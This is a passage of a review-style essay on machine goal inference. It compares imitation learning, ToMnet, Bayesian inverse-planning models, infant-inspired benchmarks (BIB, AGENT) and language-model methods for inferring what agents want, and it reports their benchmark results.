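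GRAIL's advantage was largest when the agent behaved wastefully and there were many goals. When the agent was optimal and there were only two or four goals, GRAQL usually did better, because its assumption was correct. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.34, so small differences mean little. Elhadad and colleagues also tested a second environment, where a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets. They report that GRAIL gained up to about 0.4 over another comparison method when the arm's movements were noisy.

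Direct copying needed only seven demonstrations per goal in the grid and about five seconds of training, compared with roughly 300 seconds for GRAQL. But GRAIL cannot recognise a goal missing from its list, and it needs another policy for each new goal. The tests used artificial biases and did not change how the environment worked. A learned policy records how the agent behaved under the old conditions, so it may not help if the park closes.

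### Can labelled examples replace assumptions?

GRAIL and the known-rewards method both learn from examples in which someone has already stated the goal. In a discussion of Armstrong's post *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, the commenter steve2152 argued that enough of these examples would make the choice of inductive bias less important. People learn what a doorknob is from a few typical examples, without a precise definition or a special mental module. Similarly, aliens who had watched many humans and seen labelled examples of "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted" could form a rough concept of wanting. With an astronomical number of examples, the learner would need no inductive bias, because it could look up the answer in a table.

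Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people place on agents. He added that two very different interpretations can be equally valid. In a follow-up, *dehumanisation errors*, he argued that people interpret one another similarly enough to provide a rough standard, and that interpretations that depart from it are mistaken.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The theorem Armstrong defends is about what a learner can infer from behaviour alone, and a label adds a human judgment about what the behaviour was for. One of the commenter's examples is that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. Labels are a practical way to supply such assumptions without writing them all down, but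 they pass on the labellers' errors.

A table of examples also doesn't cover cases that nobody has labelled. The learner has to generalise to them, and its inductive bias determines how. The commenter accepts that the concept would be unclear in unusual cases. Those are often the cases where it matters whether something is a preference or a bias, as with the bidder whose offers followed the auctioneer's numbers. People may also disagree about how to label them.

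Experimenters can create some labels themselves. Filan mentioned that economists sometimes pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. The reward is then known only if the person treats probabilities rationally, so this method could mislead an observer who is trying to learn how people misjudge probabilities.

Shah and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of planner still matters even when many labels are available. Their known-rewards method trained on 7,000 complete policies labelled with the exact reward of every square, which are far better labels than anyone could collect for human motives. When the demonstrator was optimal, it earned only 86.9% of the maximum reward, while an exact planner with no labels earned 98.1%.

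## Do networks with a built-in model of agents generalise better?

Shah and colleagues built a planning calculation into their networks, then adjusted it through training. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, left out the planner. Their theory-of-mind network, ToMnet, learns only to predict behaviour and doesn't have to produce a reward function. They argued that writing a model of agents by hand becomes intractable as tasks and agents grow more complex, so an observer should learn one instead.

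ToMnet does have some built-in structure, but it concerns how to organise information about an agent rather than how the agent plans. A *character net* turns each recording of the agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = Σ f(past episode)

Here f is a neural network, and the sum runs over however many episodes are available. A *mental-state net* combines e_char with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to produce a second list. A *prediction net* takes both lists and the current state, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the object it will finally take, and the places it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts together. After training, the network's weights act like a prior over agents in general, and e_char acts like a posterior about one of them.

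The simplest experiment used agents that moved at random, because Bayes' rule gives the exact ideal prediction for them. Each agent had fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put. In one population, nearly every agent kept repeating a single action. In another, most agents mixed their actions. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer should raise the probability of another left step from 0.20 to 0.96 in the first population, but only to 0.25 in the second. ToMnets trained on 1,000 agents from one population came close to the ideal predictions for that population, but predicted agents from other populations less well. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to allow for both kinds of agent.

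Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that planned optimally to reach one of four objects in a grid. After observing one past episode, ToMnet could predict which object a new agent would seek on a different map. With no past episodes, it still predicted that an agent would take the only object within reach. When a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving, the network also learned to take effort into account. If an agent had made a long trip to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby one again.

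In a further test, the agents were themselves neural networks. Some could not see the map, some could see their surroundings but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 agents, ToMnet could tell these kinds apart in another 120 without labels. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls on their left and those that followed walls on their right, a difference the researchers had not noticed. ToMnet passed a test of false beliefs too, in which an object moved while the agent could not see it.

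All these agents were new to the network, but they came from the same populations as the training agents and acted in similar grids. The results therefore show that ToMnet can learn a good prior for a familiar population, but not what it predicts when the situation changes.

### Tests modelled on infant experiments

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) is a test of this kind. Each episode starts with eight *familiarisation trials*, short animations that show how an agent behaves. For example, the agent might repeatedly go to a blue object on the left and ignore a red one on the right. The objects then swap places for a single test trial. In the expected version, the agent goes to the blue object in its new place. In the unexpected version, it goes left again, to the red one. A system passes if it rates the unexpected version as more surprising, and guessing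 would succeed half the time. A system that only matches movements will fail, because the unexpected path looks more like the earlier ones.

Other tests check whether a system tracks each agent's preferences separately, and whether it allows for an agent taking its second choice when walls surround its favourite. The *instrumental action* tests check whether it predicts that an agent will fetch a key only when a barrier blocks its goal. The efficiency tests check whether it predicts that agents will take direct routes, except for agents that have already moved inefficiently.

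Gandhi and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark's 28,000 training episodes different from its tests. When a training episode has two objects, both are right next to the agent, so choosing between them involves almost no navigation. In the episodes with keys, the barrier surrounds the agent instead of the object. Every training episode ends in the expected way.

Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three learned the training tasks but did poorly on many of the tests. In the preference test, two of the three networks predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The other network scored well below chance because it had learned the agent's usual destination rather than which object the agent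 chose.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses a hand-written model of agents. Each agent has its own preferences over objects and its own efficiency, which is the β of a Boltzmann-rational planner. In each trial, the agent uses its preferences to pick a goal from the objects it can reach and plans a route to it. The model is *hierarchical* because an agent's preferences and efficiency carry over from one trial to the next, so the observer can learn them.

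The prior over preferences treats all objects alike. If an agent has chosen the blue object k times in n trials with two objects, the probability that it will choose blue next is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight blue choices out of eight, the probability of blue is 9/10, compared with 1/2 for an agent the model has not seen before. The prior over β leans towards efficient agents, but eight trials of wandering lower the estimate, so another detour causes little surprise. The model rates a test trial as implausible if the trial sharply changes the inferred goal or efficiency, or if the agent's movements were improbable.

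Researchers have since tested two more networks on the benchmark. VT (Hein and Diepold, 2022) applies a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to video. IRENE, introduced in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023), represents each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. The table shows how often each system rated the unexpected version as more surprising.

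| Test | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Three networks from 2021 | VT | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7% | 26.3–48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% |
| Different agents' preferences | 99.2% | 48.2–50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | 74.0–81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Efficiency | 96.0% | 82.5–88.8% | 77.1% | 94.7% |
| Instrumental actions | 98.5% | 67.0–79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% |

The later networks, VT and IRENE, nearly closed the gap on efficiency and narrowed it considerably elsewhere, but neither did well on every test. VT learned that agents have preferences but did not connect those preferences to particular agents. IRENE was better at distinguishing between agents but performed at chance on the basic preference test.

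### How much of the gap is due to the model of agents?

The Bayesian model had several advantages that have little to do with inferring goals. For example, it read the exact positions of objects from data files, whereas the networks from 2021 worked from images. This difference in input probably does not explain most of the gap, because IRENE also built its graphs from those files and still scored 48.5% on preference.

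Tan and colleagues also wrote the rules of the environment into their model, including what a key does. The networks had to learn about keys from 4,000 episodes in which a barrier enclosed the agent. When a barrier blocked the object instead, the 2021 networks scored 47% to 63%, compared with 99.7% for the Bayesian model. This difference is partly due to the Bayesian model's built-in knowledge of locks and barriers. The model's rule that agents ignore objects they cannot reach is also very close to what the inaccessible-goal test measures.

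The scoring differed too. The networks were trained only on expected endings, and their surprise score was their largest prediction error. Tan and colleagues tuned their plausibility ratings on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible behaviour, and they set one of the weights by hand. For this reason, Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the Bayesian model, and they also cited the Bayesian model's strong assumptions. Tan and colleagues did not test the model without each of its measures of surprise, so the effect of the tuning is unknown.

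The efficiency results suggest that the built-in model of agents mattered most when the agent had behaved inefficiently. In those cases the Bayesian model scored 96.6% and the 2021 networks scored 50% to 74%. When the agent had always been efficient, the video-predicting network from 2021 scored over 99%, slightly better than the Bayesian model. The networks had learned that agents take short routes, but most of them did not adjust this expectation to the agent they were watching. The hierarchical prior was there to let the Bayesian model learn about an individual from a few trials, and a better view of the objects would not have given the networks that ability.

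### Giving both models the same information

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a second benchmark from that year, removes the difference in inputs. It uses three-dimensional animations of agents that climb ramps, jump over walls and cross bridges. Its four scenarios cover preferences between objects, efficient movement, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will make for each object. As in BIB, the system watches an agent and then rates how surprising the agent's next behaviour is.

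Shu and colleagues compared ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet that represents the scene as a graph, with a Bayesian model called BIPaCK. BIPaCK rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator and plans a path that gives the agent the most reward for the least effort. The likelihood of the observed path falls as it departs from the planned one:

P(observed path) ∝ exp(−0.2 × distance from planned path)

In the main results, both models received the true positions of all the objects, and both used the training data.

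| Model | Types of test seen in training | One type left out of training | One whole scenario left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |

A single human observer averaged 91%, so ToMnet-G was about as good as a person on familiar types of test. Most of BIPaCK's advantage appeared in new situations.

ToMnet-G's errors suggest that it had learned shortcuts. In some preference tests, the agent never wanted the object behind the harder obstacle. ToMnet-G scored 100% on these by predicting that the agent would avoid that obstacle, but only 57% and 67% on the versions where this rule did not help. In one efficiency test, the surprising video showed the agent passing through a wall. BIPaCK scored 100% on this test, but ToMnet-G scored 5% when it had not trained on this type of test, which means it nearly always rated passing through the wall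 as the less surprising option.

That error is more about physics than goals, and BIPaCK had a physics simulator from the start. The effort scenario is a fairer measure of goal inference. In it, the observer has to work out how much an agent values each object from the obstacles it will overcome. ToMnet-G scored 48% on the types it had not trained on, and BIPaCK scored 94%. Even this scenario requires knowing how hard the obstacles are, so the AGENT results show the combined value of planning and physics but not how much each contributes.

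Despite its built-in structure, BIPaCK sometimes predicted that the agent would walk round a low wall instead of jumping over it, because it had learned the wrong value for the effort a jump takes. Its accuracy on this type of test was between 75% and 85%. It would also need an accurate reconstruction of the scene and its physics to work outside a simulation. Bortoletto and colleagues tested IRENE only on BIB, so its results do not show whether a better graph network would close the gap on AGENT.

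### A network that separates wants from beliefs

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, gave their network, BDIBottleneck, fewer built-in assumptions than either Bayesian model but more than ToMnet. The network has to predict where an agent is going from separate estimates of what the agent wants and believes, but it has no built-in planner or physics.

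The agents are simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each walk, the pedestrian picks a category, chooses a place in that category that they believe is open, and takes a path there that is close to the shortest.

BDIBottleneck reads ten of the pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. From the past and recent walks it estimates the pedestrian's preferences p and beliefs b. It then predicts the destination from

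(p, b, z)

where z is a summary of the current walk. Earlier walks can affect the prediction only through p and b, which is the bottleneck in the network's name. Training supplies the pedestrian's true preferences, beliefs and destination, but the network has to infer them all in the tests.

The most informative comparison is with a network called AuxContext. It has the same inputs and also learns to estimate preferences and beliefs from the same labels, but it predicts the destination directly from its summaries of the walks. Any difference in their accuracy should come from the bottleneck. The table shows how often each method's top choice among the 24 destinations was correct after it had seen half of a walk. "New beliefs" means combinations of places the agent believes are closed that did not occur in training.

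| Method | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians | Familiar pedestrians, new beliefs | New pedestrians, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| All walks, no labels for preferences or beliefs | 31.5% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| AuxContext | 31.5% | 27.5% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| BDIBottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.8% | 40.4% | 34.0% | 39.8% |

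The new pedestrians were probably easier to predict, since the Bayesian method did better on them. But AuxContext did worse on them when the beliefs were familiar, while BDIBottleneck did about the same. Training used only 15 pedestrians, so a network with direct access to their past walks might have learned habits that other people don't share, whereas the bottleneck discards most of that detail.

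The Bayesian method combines past visits with the knowledge that pedestrians take short paths, which matters more as the walk continues. When the whole walk was visible and the beliefs were new, the Bayesian method was right about 94% of the time, compared with 52% to 56% for BDIBottleneck. One reason is that BDIBottleneck averages over all the steps, so it gives little weight to the last one, which shows where the pedestrian stopped.

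Doering and colleagues also found that accuracy fell substantially when they removed the network's estimate of preferences. Removing its estimate of beliefs changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the improved predictions came mainly from estimating preferences. Beliefs were also hard to infer. The network's F1 score for identifying the places a pedestrian thought were closed was about 0.39, rising to 0.52 when training included many more false beliefs.

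Further training runs cast doubt on the bottleneck's advantage. With the same default settings but five random starting points instead of three, AuxContext was right 25.3% of the time and BDIBottleneck 19.6%. When false beliefs were common, the scores were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. BDIBottleneck's results also varied more between runs. Doering and colleagues conclude that BDIBottleneck is competitive with AuxContext, and that its distinctive benefit is letting a user change the estimated preferences or beliefs and see how the prediction changes.

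These edits worked much better for preferences than for closures. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with an interest in a single category raised the predicted probability of going to a place in that category by about 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. When Doering and colleagues made the same changes to the simulated pedestrians and let them choose again, the network's top prediction matched the new destination only 6% to 22% of the time.

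The network's structure also depends on labels for preferences and beliefs, which nobody has for real people. Doering and colleagues suggest using approximate labels, such as the places a person often visits to indicate preferences, and changes of route after a public announcement to indicate beliefs.

### Could more training replace the structure?

People who build a model of agents by hand have to anticipate the objects, actions and goals it will have to handle, and do more of this work for every new environment, whereas a network needs only more examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiment with random agents shows that a network can learn a nearly ideal prior this way. On this view, the networks that failed on BIB and AGENT may only have had too little experience. AGENT has 1,920 training trials, and Shu and colleagues suggest that pre-training on a wider variety of scenes might help.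 Infants need only a few trials in the laboratory, but they have already had months of experience with people and objects.

Researchers are having a similar argument about how machines learn physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) argues for scale, while *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests that video may not be enough. Both papers study how objects behave, which an observer can see, whereas an agent's goal is hidden and several goals may fit the same movements.

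When a network learns to infer goals, the variety of its training examples probably matters more than their number. The BIB networks had already learned their training tasks, but those tasks never offered a choice between a nearby object and a preferred one further away. "Agents go to the nearest object" and "agents go to the object they prefer" could therefore both fit the training data. More episodes of the same kind would not separate these rules, but a few in which the preferred object is further away would. Without such episodes, the network's inductive bias determines which rule it learns.

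Such a bias doesn't have to be a planner. VT raised the best neural score on the preference test from 48% to 81% with a general-purpose design. But it scored 34% on the test with inefficient agents, worse than any of the earlier networks, so its design lacked something the Bayesian model had. IRENE achieved its best results only when it trained on all four kinds of task, and unrelated tasks sometimes helped where similar ones did not. But ToMnet-N, a later version of ToMnet with more varied environments, still relied mainly on recognising patterns, according to an assessment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025).

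These comparisons indicate that a correct model of agents and their surroundings generalises much better than a network without one when the training data are at most tens of thousands of simple examples. They do not show what a much larger network would do, because they involve small networks and do not measure how performance on new situations changes as the network or the training data grow.

The Bayesian models have not been shown to scale either, because their builders knew the rules of each benchmark and there were few possible goals. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) introduced eight harder tasks, most of them with several agents that imitate, help or hinder one another, or that hold false beliefs. The paper's transformer improved on the 2021 networks' scores for preferences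 and inaccessible goals in BIB, but did poorly on the new tasks. The hierarchical Bayesian model predicts one agent at a time, so someone would have to build in how agents respond to each other before it could attempt most of the new tasks.

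## Can language models supply the knowledge about goals that behaviour lacks?

The Bayesian models that did best on BIB and AGENT relied on goals, obstacles and rules that their builders had written in by hand. A language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text, might supply some of this knowledge instead, because much human writing is about what people want and how they try to get it. To predict how "She ran back into the house because she had forgotten her" continues, the network has to give "keys" a higher probability than "curtains". Its training text also describes missed deadlines, bad bargains and broken resolutions, so it could learn which goals and mistakes are common.

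A system can use a language model in three ways. It can ask the model directly what an agent wants. It can have the model describe the situation or list possible goals, and leave the inference to a planner and Bayes' rule. Or it can have the model estimate how likely each action would be under each goal, which a planner normally does.

### Asking for the goal directly

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each model received the rules, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and some or all of the actions in an agent's plan. It had to give every goal a probability and name the most likely one, with ties allowed. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. For comparison, a conventional program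 looked for *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a goal must include, and chose the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already completed.

The table shows how often each method was correct, with the average number of goals it named in brackets.

| Share of the plan seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (1.3) | 67% (4.9) | 47% (4.6) | 44% (4.1) |
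| 50% | 69% (1.1) | 77% (2.7) | 45% (1.7) | 36% (2.0) |
| 100% | 99% (1.2) | 97% (1.3) | 79% (1.3) | 45% (1.8) |

A fifth method, the small model Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead came partly from naming almost five goals at once, but the model also made good use of further evidence. It may have beaten the more capable GPT-5.4 because it wrote much more before answering, between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem compared with about 1,200.

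Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge and failed to use the evidence. That seems too strong, because GPT-4o shortened its list of possible goals with little loss of accuracy. In the block problems, it named an average of 5.3 of about 20 goals at first and 2.0 at the end. Its lists included the true goal 43.5% of the time at first and 41.3% at the end, compared with 26% and 10% for random lists of the same lengths. GPT-4o used some of the evidence, though far less than the landmark program did.

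The goals in these problems were arrangements of blocks, packages and the like, so knowing what people usually want was little help.

### Leaving the inference to a planner

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model only to translate. Their scenarios describe a game show in which a player crosses an obstacle course to reach one of three trophies. In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south.

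GPT-3.5 turns these sentences into code that places the trophies on a map, states the rules and records Alice's moves. NIPE discards any translation that doesn't run. A planner then finds the cheapest route to each trophy. The prior probability of a trophy is proportional to 1 divided by the cost of reaching it, and the likelihood is the same Boltzmann rule as in the corridor. Suppose that β is 1, that each step costs 1, and that picking up a trophy also costs 1 and ends the game. The probabilities are then:

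| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching and taking it | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Before Alice moves | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| After three steps south | 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After four steps south | 0.0001 | 0.156 | 0.844 |

The first three steps are equally probable whether Alice wants silver or bronze, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy. A player who wanted silver would take this step with probability 0.088, and one who wanted bronze with probability 0.711, so it multiplies the odds for bronze by about 8. People and NIPE strongly favoured bronze, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

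Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.927 with people's, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 alone and 0.100 for GPT-3.5 alone. Since GPT-3.5 was also NIPE's translator, most of the improvement probably came from the planner. The comparison slightly favoured NIPE, because its translator was given two or three worked examples and the models answering directly were given none. GPT-4 did worst when the scenario had an unusual rule, that a key opens only doors of a different colour, and its correlation with people's answers was then close to zero.

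*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to pictures. In its system, LIRAS, the model Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and images, then writes the rules of the environment and a description of the agent, including its possible goals and what it can see. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then does the inference. The table shows correlations with people's judgments. In the third column, Gemini wrote the same descriptions but also gave the final answer itself.

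| What people judged | Gemini alone | Gemini with its own descriptions | OpenAI's o3 alone | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| How costly the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Which gem a player wants, ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
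| The same, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| The same, keys that open only other colours | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Writing the descriptions helped Gemini on only some tasks, and never as much as adding the inference engine did. But o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, matched or beat LIRAS on two of these six tasks, so better language models may need the engine less. LIRAS works only in small grid worlds, and someone has to specify the possible actions.

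Neither system uses the language model to estimate which goals people are likely to have. NIPE's prior depends only on distance, and LIRAS treats all the goals on its list as equally likely. Both also assume Boltzmann-rational agents, whose only mistakes are random. These experiments therefore show that a language model can save researchers the work of describing each task by hand, but they don't test whether it can supply information about human motives or typical errors.

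### Using a language model to predict actions

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave the language model a larger role. In their method, LAIP, the language model generates the hypotheses and also estimates how likely each action would be under each one.

Their main example is an agent looking for lunch. From its first room, it can see only the Chinese restaurant, which is open. It walks on until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. GPT-4o first lists 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes. At each step, it receives the agent's position and what the agent can see from there, and estimates the probability of each possible move under each hypothesis. Ordinary arithmetic then applies Bayes' rule. With three hypotheses,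 equal priors and invented estimates, the calculation looks like this:

| | Prefers Japanese, then Chinese | Prefers Chinese | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on towards the Japanese restaurant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Turns back after seeing that it is closed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chooses Chinese over Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Final probability | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If the Japanese restaurant had been open, an agent that preferred it would rarely have turned back. Lowering that estimate from 0.9 to 0.05 reduces the final probability of the first hypothesis to 0.16 and makes "no preference" the most likely, at 0.51.

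In the experiment, LAIP gave a 48.4% probability to the hypothesis that the agent preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2%, or 11.9% when prompted to think step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

A second experiment tested LAIP on ten different paths with seven language models. LAIP's answers correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer for all seven models, but none of the models' answers did when they were asked directly. When the language models also had to do the Bayesian arithmetic, the correlation was significant for only three. Much of the benefit for the weaker models therefore came from doing the arithmetic outside the model.

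Gelpí and colleagues also used 300 questions about people searching for things in an apartment. LAIP with GPT-4 chose the right goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Its advantage over GPT-4 alone almost disappeared when the person searching had a false belief about where something was (46.6% against 42.7%).

Everyday knowledge mattered more in a test about a colleague called Alice, who liked Thai and Indian food. In three of four scenes she ate something else because of illness or what was available. LAIP gave her true tastes a combined probability of 37.1%, while GPT-4o alone gave them 4.7% and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food. However, another language model played Alice, so the test doesn't show how well LAIP predicts real people.

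Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested real people, but only five. Each person worked with a robot arm to build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. For each of four pictures the person might have, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do, then rated how well the predictions matched the person's actual moves. The robot used these ratings as likelihoods, so it did not have to solve a planning problem for every picture.

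The task took an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 when the same system ran without it. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. The average probability of the correct picture rose with each update, but there were only two updates per task.

A language model that predicts actions could in principle account for typical human mistakes that a Boltzmann-rational planner does not model. None of these experiments tested this.

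### Small changes to the wording

A language model's goal attributions are of little use if they depend on irrelevant details of phrasing. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from *theory-of-mind* tests, in which the model has to say what characters in a story believe, want or intend. In a typical false-belief test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model should answer that the owner will look for it where they left it.

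*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known failure that Tomer Ullman reported in 2023. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, its answers often failed to reflect that the person could see the popcorn.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories with alterations like these, so that models could not have seen them in training. On ten of the stories, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored between 0.85 and 1 out of 1 on average. Claude scored 1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and 0.70 with it switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected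 itself when asked why.

On the other four stories, every model scored 0 except GPT-5, which averaged 0.25. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude labelled the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu would presumably notice at once that the flower was gone.

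Studies of the models' internal activity have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used the activity of two small models to read a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. Altering that activity changed the models' answers. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies parts of Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a belief differs from reality. The same parts respond when a photograph is out of date, so they are not specific to minds. Such a general mechanism can still give correct answers about beliefs, but finding it is not evidence that the model has a separate understanding of people.

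### From answering questions to acting

An AI system that assists people has to use its inferences as well as state them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared the two abilities directly. In the acting version of a task, the model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. In the question version, it read a story in which this had already happened and had to answer every question about it correctly. The results for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs were:

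| Model | Passed the question version | Passed the acting version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models answered questions slightly better than GPT-5 but were much worse at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it was the only model to beat the human participants. It passed the acting version of 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it failed, so a wrong answer was a poor guide to what this model could do. GPT-5 and the three other newer models all varied more than people did when the same task moved to a different setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding.

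These tasks specify which beliefs the model should produce, so it doesn't have to infer them from anyone's behaviour. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested that inference in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate its opponent's belief from past moves, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true belief. In a separate test, its estimates of the belief had about twice the squared error of always guessing 50%. A small predictor trained on this game did better from the same moves, so the moves did contain useful information. The opponents were artificial and had only two possible actions, but the result suggests that GPT-5.4 was much better at using knowledge of another agent's mind than at inferring it.

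An observer also has to keep its own knowledge separate from the agent's. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of language models could choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model had a profession, and some of the words suited one profession or the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession, and Gemini struggled to find it unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Smaller models often treated their private knowledge as shared. In goal inference, an observer who knows that a café is closed could make the same mistake by assuming that a person heading there also knows, and so conclude that the person just wants a walk.

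### What a prior from human text can settle

Like labelled examples, a language model supplies normative assumptions, so it does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Its assumptions come from the people who wrote its training text.

This helps most when several explanations fit the behaviour equally well. In the corridor, an observer who gave contrary agents a 1% chance could never become more than 99% sure of goal A. A language model that estimated this chance at one in a million would raise the limit to 99.9999%, but watching the agent walk would not show whether one in a million was right.

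The same is true of the bidder whose offers followed the auctioneer's numbers. Psychologists have written a lot about anchoring, and hardly anyone describes wanting to name prices near a number they just heard, so a language model would probably call the pattern a bias rather than a preference. The text that models learn from also includes considered judgments as well as snap ones. For example, many people have written about wanting to stop smoking, which could keep a model from concluding that every smoker wants to be offered cigarettes.

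The model also inherits the errors and disagreements in its training text. When American and Indian readers explain the same act differently, its answer will depend on whose explanations it was trained on and the wording of the question. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which a system could then spread and entrench.

The harm from a language model's errors depends on what the system uses the model for. If the model gives the true goal too low a prior, more evidence can correct the error, but not if the model never proposes that goal. Errors in the likelihoods can grow with more data. If the model overstates the odds for one goal by 10% at every action, the odds will be too high by a factor of about 117 after 50 actions.

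Common tests of these systems can hide errors that the systems share with people. NIPE and LIRAS were scored on how closely they matched people's judgments. If people consistently misread a certain kind of behaviour, a system that made the same mistake would score higher than one that got the goal right.

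## Can these methods find the goals of trained AI agents?

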